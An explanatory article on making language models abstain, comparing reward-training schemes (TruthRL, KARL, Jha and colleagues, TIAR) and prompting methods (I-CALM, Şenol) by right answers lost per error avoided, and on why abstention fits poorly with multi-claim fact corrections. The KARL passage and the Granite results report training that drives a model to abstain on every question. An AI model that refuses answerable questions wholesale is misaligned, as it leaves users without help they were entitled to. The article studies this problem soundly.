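An LLM judge rated the number critic's accuracy between 4.7 and 5 out of 5, and the topic critic's only 2.9 to 4.1. Yet in all four combinations of model and dataset, removing the topic critic lowered the overall quality of the replies more than removing the other two critics together, though in one the difference was tiny. Checking that replies stay on topic seems to be both the hardest of the checks and the most useful.

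Repairing details also doesn't ensure that a reply refutes the claim. Xu and colleagues compared MisMitiFact with an earlier system, MisinfoCorrect, giving both the same evidence. MisMitiFact's replies were more faithful to the evidence in three of the four combinations but scored lower for refutation in all four. The differences were modest, and the replies came from old models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Even so, the results show why developers should measure refutation separately when they add a fact-checking step.

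### Training a model to abstain

Instead of repairing a doubtful answer, a model can withhold it. Kalai and colleagues' remedy for guessing was to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention, and developers can build the same rule into training. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The size of the push depends on the answer's advantage:

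$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why this needs three levels of reward. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, both score 0 and the model learns nothing from the difference. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead and the abstention still earns 0, the average is −0.5, so the abstention gets a normalized advantage of +1 and the error gets −1.

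*KARL* (2026) identifies a flaw in this scheme. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference between rewards. If the reward were −0.9 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the advantages would still be +1 and −1. On questions that a model never gets right, training therefore pushes it equally hard towards abstaining, however small the difference. The model can then start to abstain on everything. Once all its responses to a question are the same, it has no difference in reward to learn from, so it keeps abstaining.

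In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, *r*, while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four possible answers plus "I don't know". Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

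| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65 / 27 / 7 | 45 / 49 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The break-even points explain much of this. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 there is no reason to abstain, and neither model did. Granite was right less than half the time, so if it couldn't tell which answers it knew, its best policy at 0.3 was to abstain from everything, which it did. Qwen kept answering, but compared with the untrained version, it gave up about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided.

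Whether Qwen improved depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With one point off for each wrong answer, as in the AA-Omniscience index, the untrained version and the most cautious version both scored 38. With three points off, the untrained version would score −17 and the most cautious version 17. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

Training by reward alone didn't teach Granite to abstain on open-ended maths problems. The model had almost never answered "I don't know", so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. After training, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain before the reward training, by randomly replacing 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". This version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They present this favourably because the untrained model had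 been wrong 54% of the time. But compared with reward training alone, teaching abstention first lowered right answers by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only eight.

A reward for abstaining may work better if it adapts to each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how sure the model is from its several attempts at a question, and adjusts the reward accordingly. This method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, only just over half, without reducing accuracy.

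### Asking a model to abstain

A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% without this prompt and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong.

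The parts of the prompt had different effects. Without the points, the model answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%. Just telling models to say "I don't know" if unsure had unpredictable results. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

The models don't seem to use the points to work out when to answer. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score only above 70% confidence, yet just 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. In a separate test, raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have stopped the model from answering unless it was almost certain, but the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed (42% and 43%). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut that share to 29%. Mentioning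 a generous reward for "I don't know" evidently encourages caution, but a developer can't use the stated points to set an exact confidence threshold.

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information a question required and rate their confidence in each item. The models answered only if their average confidence was at least 0.9. The main test used 817 multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions, so it was closer to fact-checking than a test of obscure facts would be. Across 11 models, the share of wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. The models abstained on 12.3% of the questions, but in about 69% of those cases they had chosen the right answer when required to answer.

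The next table puts the results on one scale. The last column and some of the percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şenol, short factual questions, five models | 59% → 56% | 41% → 27% | 0.2 |
| Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 45% → 36% | 52% → 20% | 0.3 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B, reward of 0.3 | 68% → 48% | 33% → 10% | 0.9 |
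| Şenol, misconceptions, 11 models | 87% → 79% | 13% → 9% | 2.0 |
| Şenol, misconceptions, GPT-5.5 alone | 90% → 83% | 11% → 9% | 3.5 |

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, abstaining was worthwhile in the first three tests but not in the last two. If an error does three times as much harm, abstaining was worthwhile for every model except GPT-5.5. Abstaining helps less when a model is usually right, because the model has few errors to withhold and will mostly withhold good answers unless it is very good at detecting its own mistakes. With misconceptions, about five-sixths of GPT-5.5's errors remained, perhaps because its training data repeated the same falsehoods many times.

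### From short answers to explanations

These results don't carry over directly to corrections, because corrections contain several claims. Zong and colleagues leave long answers to future work. Abstaining from a whole text would be much too crude. If a model is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A rule that required 75% confidence would suppress the whole text, even though each claim would easily pass on its own.

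The model therefore has to decide claim by claim, and FactCorrector's treatment of unverified claims comes closest to testing this. In the human evaluation, FactCorrector lost about 0.8 correct claims for each incorrect one it repaired. That is comparable to the trade-off for Qwen's short answers, though FactCorrector often replaces a false claim with a true one, whereas Qwen could only abstain.

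It also matters which claims a correction leaves out. If the reply to Ananda-Rajah had omitted the figure of 7,636 rough sleepers because the checker couldn't verify it, the remaining statements could all have been true, but the reply would no longer have explained what was wrong with her claim. Its precision score would have gone up, and the abstention tests would not have measured the loss of relevance.

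A writer can also keep a doubtful claim and qualify it, for example by saying that only one local official has reported it. The reward schemes can't give credit for this, because they count each response as right, wrong or "I don't know". If they rewarded every qualified statement, a model could earn the reward by adding "reportedly" to everything. A useful reward would have to depend on whether the qualification matches the evidence, which is much harder to check than whether a short answer matches an answer key.

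An uncertain reply can also do harm. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them. A bot that writes Community Notes can avoid this by posting nothing, but a chatbot has to answer the person who asked, and that person may take "I can't confirm this yet" to mean "this could be true".
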